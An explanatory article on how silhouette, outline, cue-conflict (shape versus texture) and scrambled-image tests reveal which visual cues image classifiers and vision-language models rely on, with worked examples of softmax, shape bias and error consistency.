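# Silhouette, texture and scrambled-image tests of what image classifiers rely on

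## Why accuracy does not show what a classifier looks at

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "cat" or "truck". In silhouette, texture and scrambled-image tests, an experimenter alters a picture so that some of its information disappears or becomes misleading, then checks whether the classifier's label changes. Psychologists developed most of these alterations while studying human sight, and machine vision researchers began applying them to classifiers in the mid-2010s.

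Researchers needed silhouette, texture and scrambled-image tests because accuracy, the share of ordinary photographs a classifier labels correctly, does not show how it chooses the labels. A classifier that recognizes cats by their fur can be as accurate as one that recognizes them by their outline.

### Scores, probabilities and accuracy

A standard classifier computes one score for each label in a fixed list. A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a label with score $s_i$ is $p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, which is $e$ raised to the power of that score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all labels.

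Suppose a classifier with only three labels is shown a photograph of a tabby cat lying on a sofa, and gives "cat" a score of 4, "fox" a 2 and "sofa" a 1. Raising $e$ to each score gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each of these by their sum gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Apart from rounding, the probabilities add up to 100% for any picture. If the same classifier is shown a bicycle, it still has to divide 100% among cat, fox and sofa, so it will also return some label for any altered picture, however strange.

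*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that classified a photograph of a cat using 1,000 labels. It assigned a probability of 71.1% to "tabby cat", 17.3% to "grey fox" and 3.3% to "Siamese cat". The other 997 labels shared the remaining 8%.

Researchers score such answers in two ways. Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the most probable label is the true one. Top-5 accuracy, as *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) defines it, counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the five most probable. If the official label for the example photograph is "tabby cat" and a classifier ranks "sofa" first and "tabby cat" second, the answer counts as correct only under top-5. Top-5 accuracy makes sense for photographs that show several things but have only one label.

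Both measures became standard through ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 pictures under 21,841 concepts, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Most research uses a subset fixed by the organisers of a yearly contest, with 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 pictures for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers collected the pictures from Flickr and search engines and paid crowd workers to check that each one contained the intended object. When they checked 1,500 of the test pictures by hand, they found five wrong labels. Some of the categories are narrow. For example, the subset has 120 dog breeds but no general "dog" category. Geirhos and colleagues therefore merged ImageNet labels into 16 everyday categories for comparisons with people, so that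 "tabby cat" counts as "cat".

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the contest's winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, and puts a trained human at about 5% on the same task. A lower error rate than a human's is no evidence that a program recognises objects in roughly the way people do.

This research covers three types of model, and accuracy does not show what any of them relies on. A convolutional network passes small filters over the picture, each responding to a local pattern, and its later layers combine the results over larger and larger regions. A vision transformer divides the picture into squares and lets information pass between any two squares from the first layer on. A vision-language model learns from pictures together with text, and either scores how well a caption fits a picture or answers a question about the picture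 in words. It may have no fixed list of labels, in which case the tester supplies the choices in the question.

### Cues that arrive together

A cue is a property of a picture that can reveal what the picture shows. The picture of the cat on the sofa has several cues: an outline with two pointed ears and a tail, striped fur, a grey-brown colour, and the sofa itself, where a cat is more likely to be than a bear. These cues nearly always occur together in ordinary photographs, because things shaped like cats have fur and people photograph their cats at home.

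If the outline and the fur indicate the same label in 98 of every 100 test photographs, a classifier that uses only outline and one that uses only fur will agree on those 98, so their accuracies can differ by at most two points. A gap that small could just as easily come from a difference in network size or training time. More test photographs of the same sort would not help, because they would have the same cues in the same combinations.

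Training adjusts a network to make the correct label more probable, and any cue that helps do this can be used. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that shape and texture are so closely correlated in natural images that accuracy on these images is little evidence of which one a network relies on.

There is good evidence that classifiers use the background in practice. Baker and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu, Xie and Yuille, who removed the object from each picture and found that networks still named it more often than chance, from the surroundings alone. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, suspected that a similar reliance on background explained why networks failed on isolated drawings of animals. If lions in the training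 pictures always stand in savannah, a network may give too much weight to the savannah.

BagNets are convolutional networks designed to use only small squares of a picture, without relating distant parts to one another. Geirhos and colleagues report that a BagNet limited to squares of 9 by 9 pixels reaches 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and one limited to squares of 33 by 33 pixels reaches 86.4%. ResNet-50, the ordinary network of the same design, reaches 92.9%. A square of 9 by 9 pixels can hold a tuft of fur or part of an ear, but not the outline of a whole cat. A network can therefore score high on ImageNet without using global shape, the overall form created by the arrangement of an object's parts. ResNet-50 may still use global shape, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it does.

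In 2011 the organisers of the ImageNet contest addressed part of this problem by adding a task in which the program must also draw a box around the object. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the aim was to test whether programs learn the appearance of the object itself, as opposed to its context. A correct box shows that the program can separate a cat from the sofa it sits on, but not whether it relies on the cat's outline or its fur, because both lie inside the box.

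### What it can mean to have learned "cat"

A finer behavioural test than accuracy is to alter a picture and see whether the label changes. A person still answers "cat" if the cat is shown on a lawn, printed in grey or shaved, but changes the answer if the cat is replaced with a fox in the same pose. In a behavioural test, "learning a visual concept" means keeping the label after certain changes and dropping it after others. The experimenter can record this pattern for a classifier and compare it with the human baseline, which is the answers people give to the same altered pictures under the same rules.

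Three imaginary classifiers, each of which goes by a single cue, show how the patterns come apart:

| Picture | Outline only | Fur or skin only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the cat on the sofa | cat | cat | cat |
| The same cat on a motorway | cat | cat | truck |
| Cat with an elephant's skin, on the sofa | cat | elephant | cat |
| Black silhouette of the cat on white | cat | a guess | a guess |
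| Photograph cut into squares and shuffled | a guess | cat | probably cat |

Accuracy on photographs measures only the first row. Real classifiers combine cues, so their patterns are less clear-cut. The human pattern is also not necessarily the right one for every purpose. Baker and colleagues accept that a classifier sensitive to texture or colour may be making valid use of what its training pictures contained.

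A test of this kind shows which cues a classifier uses to reach its answer, but not all the information the network holds. Suppose the outline of a cat adds 2 to the score for "cat", and elephant skin adds 3 to the score for "elephant". If nothing else counts, the network classifies a cat with elephant skin as "elephant" with a probability of 73%. Given only the cat's silhouette, the same network answers "cat" with a probability of 88%. It answers "elephant" in the first case because the skin outweighs the outline, not because it lacks information about the outline.

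A network may contain shape information that it could use, but other cues that count for more can hide it. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem. They separate three questions: whether a trained network uses shape, whether training could make a network use it, and what a formal analysis of the computations would show that a network can extract. Their own experiments address the first question, as do most other researchers' tests of classifiers. A network that labels a cat's silhouette "cat" may be responding to the whole outline or only to the two pointed ears, and Baker and colleagues criticize earlier studies that credited networks with using shape for not distinguishing these possibilities.

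### Three kinds of altered picture, and where they come from

The first kind of test uses silhouettes, which are objects filled with one flat colour so that only their outlines carry information. A silhouette of the cat in the example photograph would be a solid black shape on a white background.

Psychologists have long used reduced pictures of this sort. In 1980 Snodgrass and Vanderwart published 260 black-and-white line drawings of common objects, with measurements of how familiar each object was, how complex the drawing was and how far people agreed on its name. These measurements let different laboratories use the same pictures and know in advance what people will call them. Kubilius and colleagues tested people and networks on 61 objects from a later, coloured version of the set, each shown in colour, in greyscale and as a silhouette. For each image type, ten people saw every picture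 for a tenth of a second and chose a name from 657 options, while three convolutional networks gave their single best guess. Both people and networks did worst on the silhouettes.

However, it is hard to tell why a network misclassifies a silhouette. Geirhos and colleagues point out that networks perform poorly on any image whose statistics differ much from those of the training photographs. A network that was never trained on flat black shapes against a white background may fail for that reason alone, regardless of what it has learned about the outlines of cats. This mismatch between training and test images is called distribution shift, and it affects every kind of altered image to some degree.

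The second kind of picture avoids part of this difficulty because its shape and texture suggest different labels. If a picture has a cat's shape but an elephant's skin, the label "cat" matches the shape and "elephant" matches the texture. The network that gave the plain cat 71.1% for "tabby cat" gave a picture of this kind 63.9% for "Indian elephant".

The reasoning behind it goes back to research on how children learn words. In 1988 Landau, Smith and Jones showed two- and three-year-olds a toy, which Scientific American describes as a blue wooden U about two inches square, and told them, "This is a dax." They then brought out seven more toys. Some had the same shape in another size, some were made of cloth or sponge instead of wood, and some matched the original in size and texture but had a different shape. When asked which of these were daxes, the children went by shape. Shape and material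 normally go together, but here they pointed to different answers, so each answer showed which one the child was following.

Psychologists named this tendency the shape bias, and machine vision researchers later borrowed the name for a score they compute from a network's answers. In *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, including Linda Smith, who worked on the 1988 study, review three decades of the psychology experiments. They concede that the first study's sample and statistical tests would not meet today's standards, but still regard the tendency as robust. Its strength varies, however. English-speaking children attend more to the material when the experimenter asks about "some dax" and the substance is not solid. When an object has features that suggest a living thing, such as eyes, three-year-olds look for a match in texture as well as shape.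 The preference for shape therefore depends partly on the child and partly on the objects and the question, and there is no obvious reason why a classifier's preference should depend any less on the pictures and the permitted answers.

The third kind of picture is a patch shuffle, made by cutting a photograph into a grid of squares and putting them back in random order. In a shuffled photograph of the cat on the sofa, fur, cushion fabric and perhaps a whole eye remain, but the cat no longer has an outline.

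The scrambled-image test comes from brain imaging. In 1995 Malach, Reppas and colleagues reported object-related activity in the visual part of the brain in *Object-related activity revealed by functional magnetic resonance imaging in human occipital cortex*. Margalit, Shah and colleagues (2016) recount in *The Lateral Occipital Complex shows no net response to object familiarity* that this area, now known as the lateral occipital complex, responds more strongly to intact objects than to scrambled versions of them. The scrambled picture serves as a control because it contains much the same light, dark and detail as the original, so a difference in response must come largely from the form of the object. Laboratories still find the area in each volunteer by comparing responses to intact and scrambled pictures.

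Studies scramble images in different ways, and the differences matter. *The Emergence of Tuning to Global Shape Properties of Radial Frequency Patterns* (2023) used 225 greyscale objects, each about five squares across, and shuffled and rotated only the squares within the object's rough boundary, so a scrambled cat still filled a roughly cat-sized patch of the image. Shuffling the whole photograph, including the background, removes that hint too. Scrambling also adds a straight edge at every cut. That may be one reason why the early visual areas of the brain, which respond to local edges, react more to scrambled objects than to intact ones, a result that *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces* (2016) confirmed in ten volunteers. A classifier with filters for local edges will also respond to those cuts.

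## Recognising objects from their outlines alone

A classifier that has learned what a cat's outline looks like should be able to recognise a cat in an image with no fur texture, colour or background. Researchers test this with silhouettes, outline drawings and edge maps. People easily recognise objects in all three, but the networks of the 2010s did far better on silhouettes than on outline drawings or edge maps of the same objects, so the result depends a good deal on how the experimenter makes the picture.

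### Making the pictures

To make a silhouette, an experimenter has to separate the object from its background and then fill it in. Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of their 16 categories, and used software to turn them into two-tone pictures. They then checked every picture by hand because the software could not determine which gaps to fill. For example, a car's wheel should be black, but the hole in a doughnut should stay white. Kubilius and colleagues filled every cavity, which turns a doughnut into a plain disc. Nobody could be sure that the disc was a doughnut, so filling the hole can lower scores whatever the viewer knows about doughnuts.

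Baker and colleagues took 40 silhouettes from the internet, half of animals and half of manufactured objects. These came from drawings, so the artists had already simplified the contours. The bear, for example, consisted mostly of straight lines joining the main points of its outline.

In a silhouette, the black filling shows which side of the contour the object is on. An outline drawing shows the contour as a thin line with white on both sides, so the viewer has to work out which side the object is on. People do this without effort, but Baker and colleagues point out that convolutional networks have no obvious way to represent which region is the object and which is the background.

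An edge map also contains lines from inside the object, so one of the tabby cat would probably show its eyes and bolder stripes as well as its outline. To make the edge maps, Geirhos and colleagues turned each photograph grey, blurred it slightly and ran the Canny edge detector, a standard program that draws a thin line wherever brightness changes sharply.

| Picture | What it keeps | What it removes |
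|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | The bounding contour, and which side of it the object is on | Colour, texture, inner edges, background |
| Outline drawing | The bounding contour | All of the above, and the difference between inside and outside |
| Edge map | The bounding contour and the stronger inner edges | Colour, gradual shading, most fine texture |

Baker and colleagues also used photographs of glass figurines. A glass elephant has the outline of a real elephant, but its surface has reflections and inner edges that a real elephant lacks.

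### Scoring the answers

Researchers score a network's first choice and its top five choices on these pictures, as they do on photographs. Because networks often fail on both scores, Baker and colleagues added two measures that can pick up weaker signs of recognition. The first is the correct label's rank when all 1,000 labels are ordered by probability, which would average about 500 if the order were random. The second is the probability the network gives the correct label, compared with the 0.1% it would get if all the labels were equally probable.

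The comparison with 0.1% can mislead because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. Suppose a network gives 90% to "envelope" when the picture shows a cat. The other 999 labels share the remaining 10%, an average of about 0.01% each. "Tabby cat" could then get 0.05%, five times that average, and count as below chance even though it ranks ahead of most other labels. A mean rank can mislead too, since a few pictures with very poor results dominate it. If the correct label comes first for nine pictures and 900th for the tenth, its mean rank is about 91.

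The number of permitted labels also affects the score. A random guess is right 0.1% of the time with 1,000 labels, 1.6% with 61 and 6.25% with 16. A short list rules out many wrong answers too, because a network limited to 16 everyday objects cannot label an image "envelope". Percentages from experiments with different lists are therefore not directly comparable.

### Similar scores, opposite conclusions

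For their naming test, Kubilius and colleagues kept only the 61 drawings whose names exactly matched an ImageNet category. They left out the apple, for instance, because ImageNet has specific varieties such as Granny Smith and a network might not recognise a red one. The three networks, CaffeNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, had trained on ImageNet photographs but not on line drawings.

The networks named about 80 to 90% of the coloured drawings correctly. Their accuracy fell by about 15% on grey drawings and by about a further 30% on silhouettes, to roughly 40%. People were nearly perfect in colour, slightly worse in grey and considerably worse on silhouettes, where they still beat the networks by about 20%. The comparison isn't quite even. The networks chose among 61 names and the people among 657, but people could give a general answer such as "bird" for a peacock, which the networks could not.

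Kubilius and colleagues regarded 40% as a success. Guessing would produce only 1.6%, and the networks tended to succeed on the silhouettes that people also found easy. Some of the networks' mistakes were reasonable, such as labelling a bee "grasshopper", though they also labelled a lion "whistle". The paper concludes that such networks "genuinely learn some abstract shape representations".

Two years later, Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 and an older network, AlexNet, on glass figurines, outline drawings and black silhouettes, with all 1,000 labels available. The numbers of correct answers were as follows:

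| Pictures | Total | VGG-19, first choice | VGG-19, top five | AlexNet, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass figurines | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Outline drawings | 40 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Black silhouettes | 40 | 12 | 20 | 15 |

The networks still did poorly on the first two sets by the finer measures. VGG-19 gave the correct label a probability below 0.1% for 15 of the 20 figurines and 28 of the 40 outline drawings, and AlexNet did so for 18 figurines and 35 drawings. The correct label's mean rank was about 163 for the figurines and 328 for the outline drawings. VGG-19 came closest on a figurine of a grand piano, ranking the correct label second at 20.58%, behind "radio telescope" at 53.07%. It failed on all five of the other glass pianos the researchers tried, so the high ranking probably came from some detail of that one photograph.

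On the silhouettes, by contrast, VGG-19's first choice was correct for 12 of 40, and the correct label was among its top five for 20. Baker and colleagues describe this as largely consistent with Kubilius and colleagues' findings. They agree that the networks could not have done so well without some information about contours, but dispute how much of the contour the networks were using.

Baker and colleagues base their case mainly on the networks' wrong answers. VGG-19's first choice for a porcupine was "bald eagle", and AlexNet's for a lion was "goose". For the bear with straight edges, the top five included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which all have straight edges but not the overall form of a bear. VGG-19 also did better on manufactured objects (13 of 20 in the top five) than on animals (7 of 20). They explain that many manufactured objects have a part that identifies them,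 such as the claw of a hammer, whereas telling one four-legged animal from another usually depends on proportions. They proposed that networks respond to local shape (short pieces of contour) rather than global shape, and then tested this by rearranging the parts of silhouettes.

The two groups drew opposite conclusions partly because they judged the same result by different standards. Kubilius and colleagues compared networks with guessing, to see whether they could get any information from an outline, while Baker and colleagues compared them with people, to see whether they recognised the whole form. A network that identifies hammers by their claws would pass the first test and fail the second. The bee misclassified as a "grasshopper" fits both accounts, because the two insects have similar legs as well as similar bodies.

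However, Baker and colleagues may have set the human standard too high. They write that losing colour and inner detail hardly affects people's recognition of most objects, yet the people in the earlier experiment did considerably worse on silhouettes. How well people recognise silhouettes depends heavily on which ones they see, for how long, and how they have to answer.

### The silhouette and edge tests of Geirhos and colleagues

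Geirhos and colleagues compared people with four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) on silhouettes and edge maps of the same 160 objects. Ten people took each test. They saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

The networks were much less accurate than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on edge maps. The researchers had chosen only photographs that all four networks classified correctly, which could exaggerate any drop in accuracy on altered versions, because a network may have only just got some of the originals right. But the networks were as accurate on grey versions as on coloured ones, so the selection alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

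This order is surprising if the test measures only how much shape information a network can use. An edge map contains nearly all of the silhouette's outline and adds inner contours such as eyes and wheel rims. Baker and colleagues found a similar pattern when they redrew their 40 silhouettes as outlines. VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for 20 of the silhouettes but only three of the outlines. The contours were the same, so something else must have caused the difference.

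### Why a failure is hard to interpret

Outline drawings look very little like photographs, so distribution shift is one obstacle. VGG-19's answers suggest that it was responding mainly to the unfamiliar style. "Envelope" was its first or second choice for 14 of the 40 drawings, and was in the top five for 19. Baker and colleagues think this is probably because training photographs of envelopes also showed white surfaces, sometimes with black writing. "Corkscrew" was the first or second choice for ten. Other wrong answers, such as "hook" and "safety pin", name thin objects with empty space inside, which suggests that the network sometimes treated the drawn line as the object.

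Silhouettes have this problem too. When Baker and colleagues changed the black figures to white on a black background, VGG-19's correct answers fell from 20 of 40 to seven. With red figures on white, it got nine right, and its top five answers for a red cannon included "fire engine". Black figures may be easier because photographs taken against a bright light contain similar dark shapes. If so, VGG-19's score on the black figures depended partly on their familiarity, and the networks' 40% in the earlier experiment may have too. Geirhos and colleagues raised the same objection to their own silhouette and edge results, and moved on to cue-conflict images for that reason.

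The other obstacle is the latency problem, which is that stronger cues may be hiding shape information that the network holds. Baker and colleagues tried to deal with this by removing the competing cues. A glass figurine's misleading surface might outweigh its shape, but an outline drawing has no surface that favours one animal over another. If misleading surfaces had been hiding the networks' knowledge of shape, outline drawings should have been easier for them than figurines, but they were not.

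The "envelope" answers weaken this argument because they suggest that blank white paper isn't neutral. VGG-19 seems to have used the whiteness as evidence about the object, just as it used the shine of the glass. Baker and colleagues accept that failure on outlines does not rule out some use of shape in more natural pictures. The two obstacles are hard to avoid together, because an experimenter has to remove other cues to uncover one they may be hiding, and removing more of them makes the picture less like anything in the training set.

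The same explanation can account for the better result on silhouettes. Baker and colleagues suspect that these networks treat a bounding contour like any other edge, whether it belongs to a stripe, a reflection or a shadow. A silhouette has no inner edges, so nothing competes with the bounding contour.

### Newer models on the same silhouettes

The best models no longer score poorly on silhouettes, as models from the period of AlexNet and VGG-19 did. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 of the Geirhos silhouettes, five from each category. The ten original human participants averaged 71.9% on these pictures, and 34 of the models scored higher.

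Thirty of the models were vision-language models, which received each silhouette with a list of the 16 possible answers and replied in words. The other 15 were image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. For these, Athreya and Malladi used the remaining 80 silhouettes to compute a typical list of numbers for each category, then assigned each test silhouette to the category whose list was closest. The table shows some of the results. Its last column, error consistency, measures how much a model tends to fail on the same pictures as people.

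| Model | Type | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | | 71.9% | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional encoder | 73.8% | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | Vision transformer | 76.2% | 0.22 |
| MAE-B | Vision transformer that learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures | 38.8% | 0.19 |
| SigLIP-B/16 | Encoder that learned from pictures with captions | 83.8% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Open vision-language model | 82.3% | 0.39 |
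| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Commercial vision-language model | 83.8% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Commercial vision-language model | 85.1% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Commercial vision-language model | 77.5% | 0.59 |

The change from convolutional networks to transformers does not explain the improvement. ViT-B/16 did better than ResNet-50 by only two pictures in 80, and MAE-B, also a transformer, did far worse than either. A ResNet-50 also fell well short of people when Geirhos and colleagues used its ordinary labels. It may have done better here because its inner layers hold outline information that is little used in choosing those labels. But the new method of reading its answers also relied on silhouettes, which reduces the distribution shift, so this result cannot separate the two obstacles.

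A model's score above human accuracy is less meaningful than it seems. With only 80 pictures, the margin of error for each model is nearly ten percentage points either way, and fewer than half of the 34 models have a 95% interval entirely above the human accuracy of 71.9%. Individual people ranged from 59% to 84%, so the best of them did about as well as the strongest models. People also saw each picture only briefly, while the models had no such limit. Geirhos and colleagues published their materials years ago, so some commercial models may have been trained on these silhouettes.

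Error consistency is worth explaining because accuracy cannot show whether a model finds the same pictures difficult. Suppose a model and a person are each right on 72% of the silhouettes. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on about 60% of the pictures, since $0.72 \times 0.72 + 0.28 \times 0.28 \approx 0.60$. Error consistency is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most that was possible:

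$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

If the two actually agree on 80% of the pictures, $\kappa$ is $(0.80 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60) = 0.5$, close to the average of 0.49 for pairs of the ten people. A value of 0 would mean that their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance.

Of the 34 models that beat the human average, only Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5 reached at least 0.49. The other 30 tended to fail on different silhouettes than people did. This is some evidence that they do not use the outline as people do, though the difference in errors could also come from what the models learned about particular objects or from how they choose a name.

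Other tests also show that naming a plain outline has become easy for models. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did in late 2024 on 51 tests from clinics and psychology laboratories. The models are unlikely to have seen most of the pictures before, because these were either newly generated or scanned from clinical tests that are not available online. On simple naming tasks, including line drawings and silhouettes of objects from ImageNet categories, the models matched or beat people. Some of that advantage may be verbal, since a person can recognise an object but fail to find its name.

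The same models did much worse relative to people when they had to infer shapes from less direct evidence. They could name letters and simple shapes shown separately, but their accuracy dropped considerably when the shapes overlapped. All three scored below chance at matching shapes in which one object partly covered another. They also scored below chance at matching shapes with hidden contours, although the tests in that set had only five trials each. A person who could name a cat from its silhouette would not normally struggle with these tasks, so a good silhouette score is weaker evidence of general shape perception in a model than in a person.

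The models' success seems to depend partly on the outline belonging to something with a name. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that such models did much better on the shapes of recognisable objects than on abstract shapes, and performed well below people. Abstract shapes have no names, so failing to recall a name can't explain the errors on them. But these shapes are probably rare in the training data, so distribution shift is again a possible explanation.

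In *ChromouVQA* (2025), models that could handle clean, high-contrast silhouettes struggled when they had to separate the figure from a coloured or textured pattern, while people remained far more accurate. A black shape on white paper is already separated from its background. The models in these 2025 tests are no longer current, and the 2026 silhouette test used only plain black figures, so its high scores do not show whether newer models can pick out a figure from a patterned background.

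## Images with one object's shape and another's texture

Cue-conflict images, such as the cat with an elephant's skin, avoid some of the distribution shift that affects silhouettes and outline drawings. Their shape and texture suggest different labels, so a network's answer shows its cue preference, meaning which cue it follows when the two conflict.

Experimenters make these images either by pasting a texture into a silhouette or by using a neural network to repaint one photograph with the texture of another.

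### Pasting a texture into a silhouette

Baker and colleagues filled 40 silhouettes, 20 of animals and 20 of manufactured objects, with surfaces cut from photographs of other things. The images included a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, a camel with zebra stripes and an elephant covered in sock fabric. They then had VGG-19 classify the images, with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five of the 40 pictures, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31. For an airplane covered in otter fur, its three most probable labels were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook", and "airplane" got a probability close to zero. The shape label's probability averaged about 10%, whereas the correct label for an ordinary photograph usually gets 90% or more. The shape label's mean rank was 209th out of 1,000. People in pilot studies had no trouble naming the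 shapes.

Baker and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the shape label and the texture label directly, whatever the network's first choice was. The texture label was more probable for 23 pictures and the shape label for 17. This is weak evidence of a preference for texture, since a fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least that uneven about four times in ten. The results for animals and manufactured objects, however, were very different:

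| Result for VGG-19 | 20 manufactured objects | 20 animals |
|---|---|---|
| First choice matched the shape | 5 | 0 |
| Shape label in the top five | 7 | 1 |
| Texture label in the top five | 3 | 4 |
| Shape label more probable than texture label | 14 | 3 |
| Mean probability of the shape label | 17.90% | 1.75% |
| Mean probability of the texture label | 3.22% | 3.73% |

The texture label did about equally well in both groups, so the difference comes mainly from the shape label. Baker and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Manufactured objects come in many materials, so training may have led the network to give their surfaces less weight (a sofa can have almost any fabric, whereas leopards all have much the same fur). Animals' outlines may change too much as they move for the network to learn them. Or the network may rely on local shape, which is also how they explained its answers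 to plain silhouettes.

All three explanations predict VGG-19's better results for manufactured objects on plain black silhouettes, so those results do not show which explanation is right. The local-shape explanation also predicts that the network will give the same answers when an object's parts are in the wrong places, which is why Baker and colleagues went on to rearrange silhouettes.

### Repainting a photograph by style transfer

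Geirhos and colleagues made their main set of images with style transfer, a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published in 2016. It can redraw a photograph in the style of another image, such as a painting or a photograph of elephant skin.

Style transfer uses a convolutional network that has already learned to classify photographs. Each filter in the network produces a channel, which is a map of how strongly that filter responds at each position in the picture. One channel might have high values wherever there are fine wrinkles, and another wherever there is grey. To give a cat an elephant's skin, the program goes through four steps:

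1. It runs the photograph of the cat through the network and stores the channel values from one of the later layers. These values are the "content", and they record roughly which patterns occur where.
2. It runs the photograph of elephant skin through the network and calculates, at several layers, how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places. These correlations are the "style".
3. It runs a third picture, which can start as random noise, through the same network. It measures how far this picture's content is from the cat's and how far its style is from the elephant skin's.
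4. It changes the pixels of the third picture slightly to reduce both differences, then repeats the last two steps many times. The network itself stays the same throughout.

The correlation between channels $i$ and $j$ is

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $k$. The full table of these numbers is called a Gram matrix. Suppose a picture has only four positions, and the wrinkle channel and the grey channel both have the values 1, 0, 1, 0. Multiplying the values at each position and adding them up gives 2. If the grey wrinkles move to the other two positions, both channels become 0, 1, 0, 1 and the sum is still 2. If the wrinkles stay where they were and the grey moves, the sum is 0. The Gram matrix therefore records that the wrinkles are grey, but not where they are. This suits texture, whose statistics are the same everywhere in the image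 region.

The program minimises a weighted sum of the two differences:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}$$

Raising $\beta$ relative to $\alpha$ makes the elephant skin more prominent and the cat harder to see.

Repainting a cat with another texture can keep contours inside its outline, such as those of the eyes, while filling its silhouette with the texture removes them. Geirhos and colleagues count these inner contours as part of an object's shape. Repainting also tends to spread the texture over the background, because the program matches the style across the whole picture.

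Style transfer defines shape and texture in terms of a network's channels, and neither definition necessarily matches what people mean by those words. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the images partly for this reason.

### The cue-conflict experiment of Geirhos and colleagues

The experiment used the same 16 categories as the silhouette test: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six other objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). The shapes came from the 160 photographs used to make the silhouettes, and the textures from another 48 photographs, three per category. The animal textures were usually close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so the researchers used photographs of many bottles side by side. These textures still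 contain small bottle shapes, so they separate texture from shape less cleanly than elephant skin does.

The researchers used only object and texture photographs that all four networks classified correctly, and replaced any others. Otherwise, a network might answer "cat" to the cat with elephant skin only because it could not recognise elephant skin.

The researchers generated five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture. The researchers left these out of the scoring, which left 1,200 images whose shape and texture conflicted.

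Ten people each saw all 1,280 images, with the same procedure as in the silhouette test. Each trial showed a small square for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 300 milliseconds, then the noise pattern for 200. (An appendix gives 200 milliseconds for the image, which better fits the reported 47-minute session.) The noise pattern makes the comparison fairer to networks that process each picture in a single pass.

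Before the test, participants practised on 320 ordinary photographs and saw one example of an altered picture. Their instructions were to click on the category they saw and to guess if unsure. The instructions included the statement that there was "no right or wrong answer" and did not mention shape or texture. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy in the tests that had a correct answer, such as the silhouettes, but not in this one.

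### Calculating shape bias

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. A score of 100% means that every such answer followed the shape, and 50% means an even split.

The formula drops every answer that matches neither cue. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, ran a ResNet-50 on the 1,200 conflict images and reported a shape bias of 22.3%, with 67.33% of answers matching one of the two cues. These percentages correspond to the following counts:

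| Answer matched | Images | Share of all 1,200 | Share of the 808 scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 180 | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Texture | 628 | 52.3% | 77.7% |
| Neither | 392 | 32.7% | dropped |

The shape bias is 180 / (180 + 628), or 22.3%. The 392 images on which the network gave a third answer, such as "clock" for a cat with elephant skin, don't affect it. A much worse network with 45 shape answers, 157 texture answers and 998 others would also score 22.3%.

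On the pasted images, VGG-19's first choice matched the shape in five of the 40 pictures and the texture in four. The formula drops the other 31 answers and gives 5/9, or 56%, which suggests a slight preference for shape. Across all 40 pictures, however, the shape label had a higher probability than the texture label in only 17, or 42.5%.

### What Geirhos and colleagues found

| Who classified the images | Shape bias |
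|---|---|
| Ten people | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

When people chose either the shape or the texture, they almost always chose the shape, while all four networks chose the texture more often than the shape. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar preference for texture in a very deep network, a very wide one and a compressed one, and in a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs from ImageNet.

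Both people and networks gave many answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, which shows that a substantial fraction of the images were hard to recognise. The scores therefore describe preferences only on the images where at least one cue was recognised.

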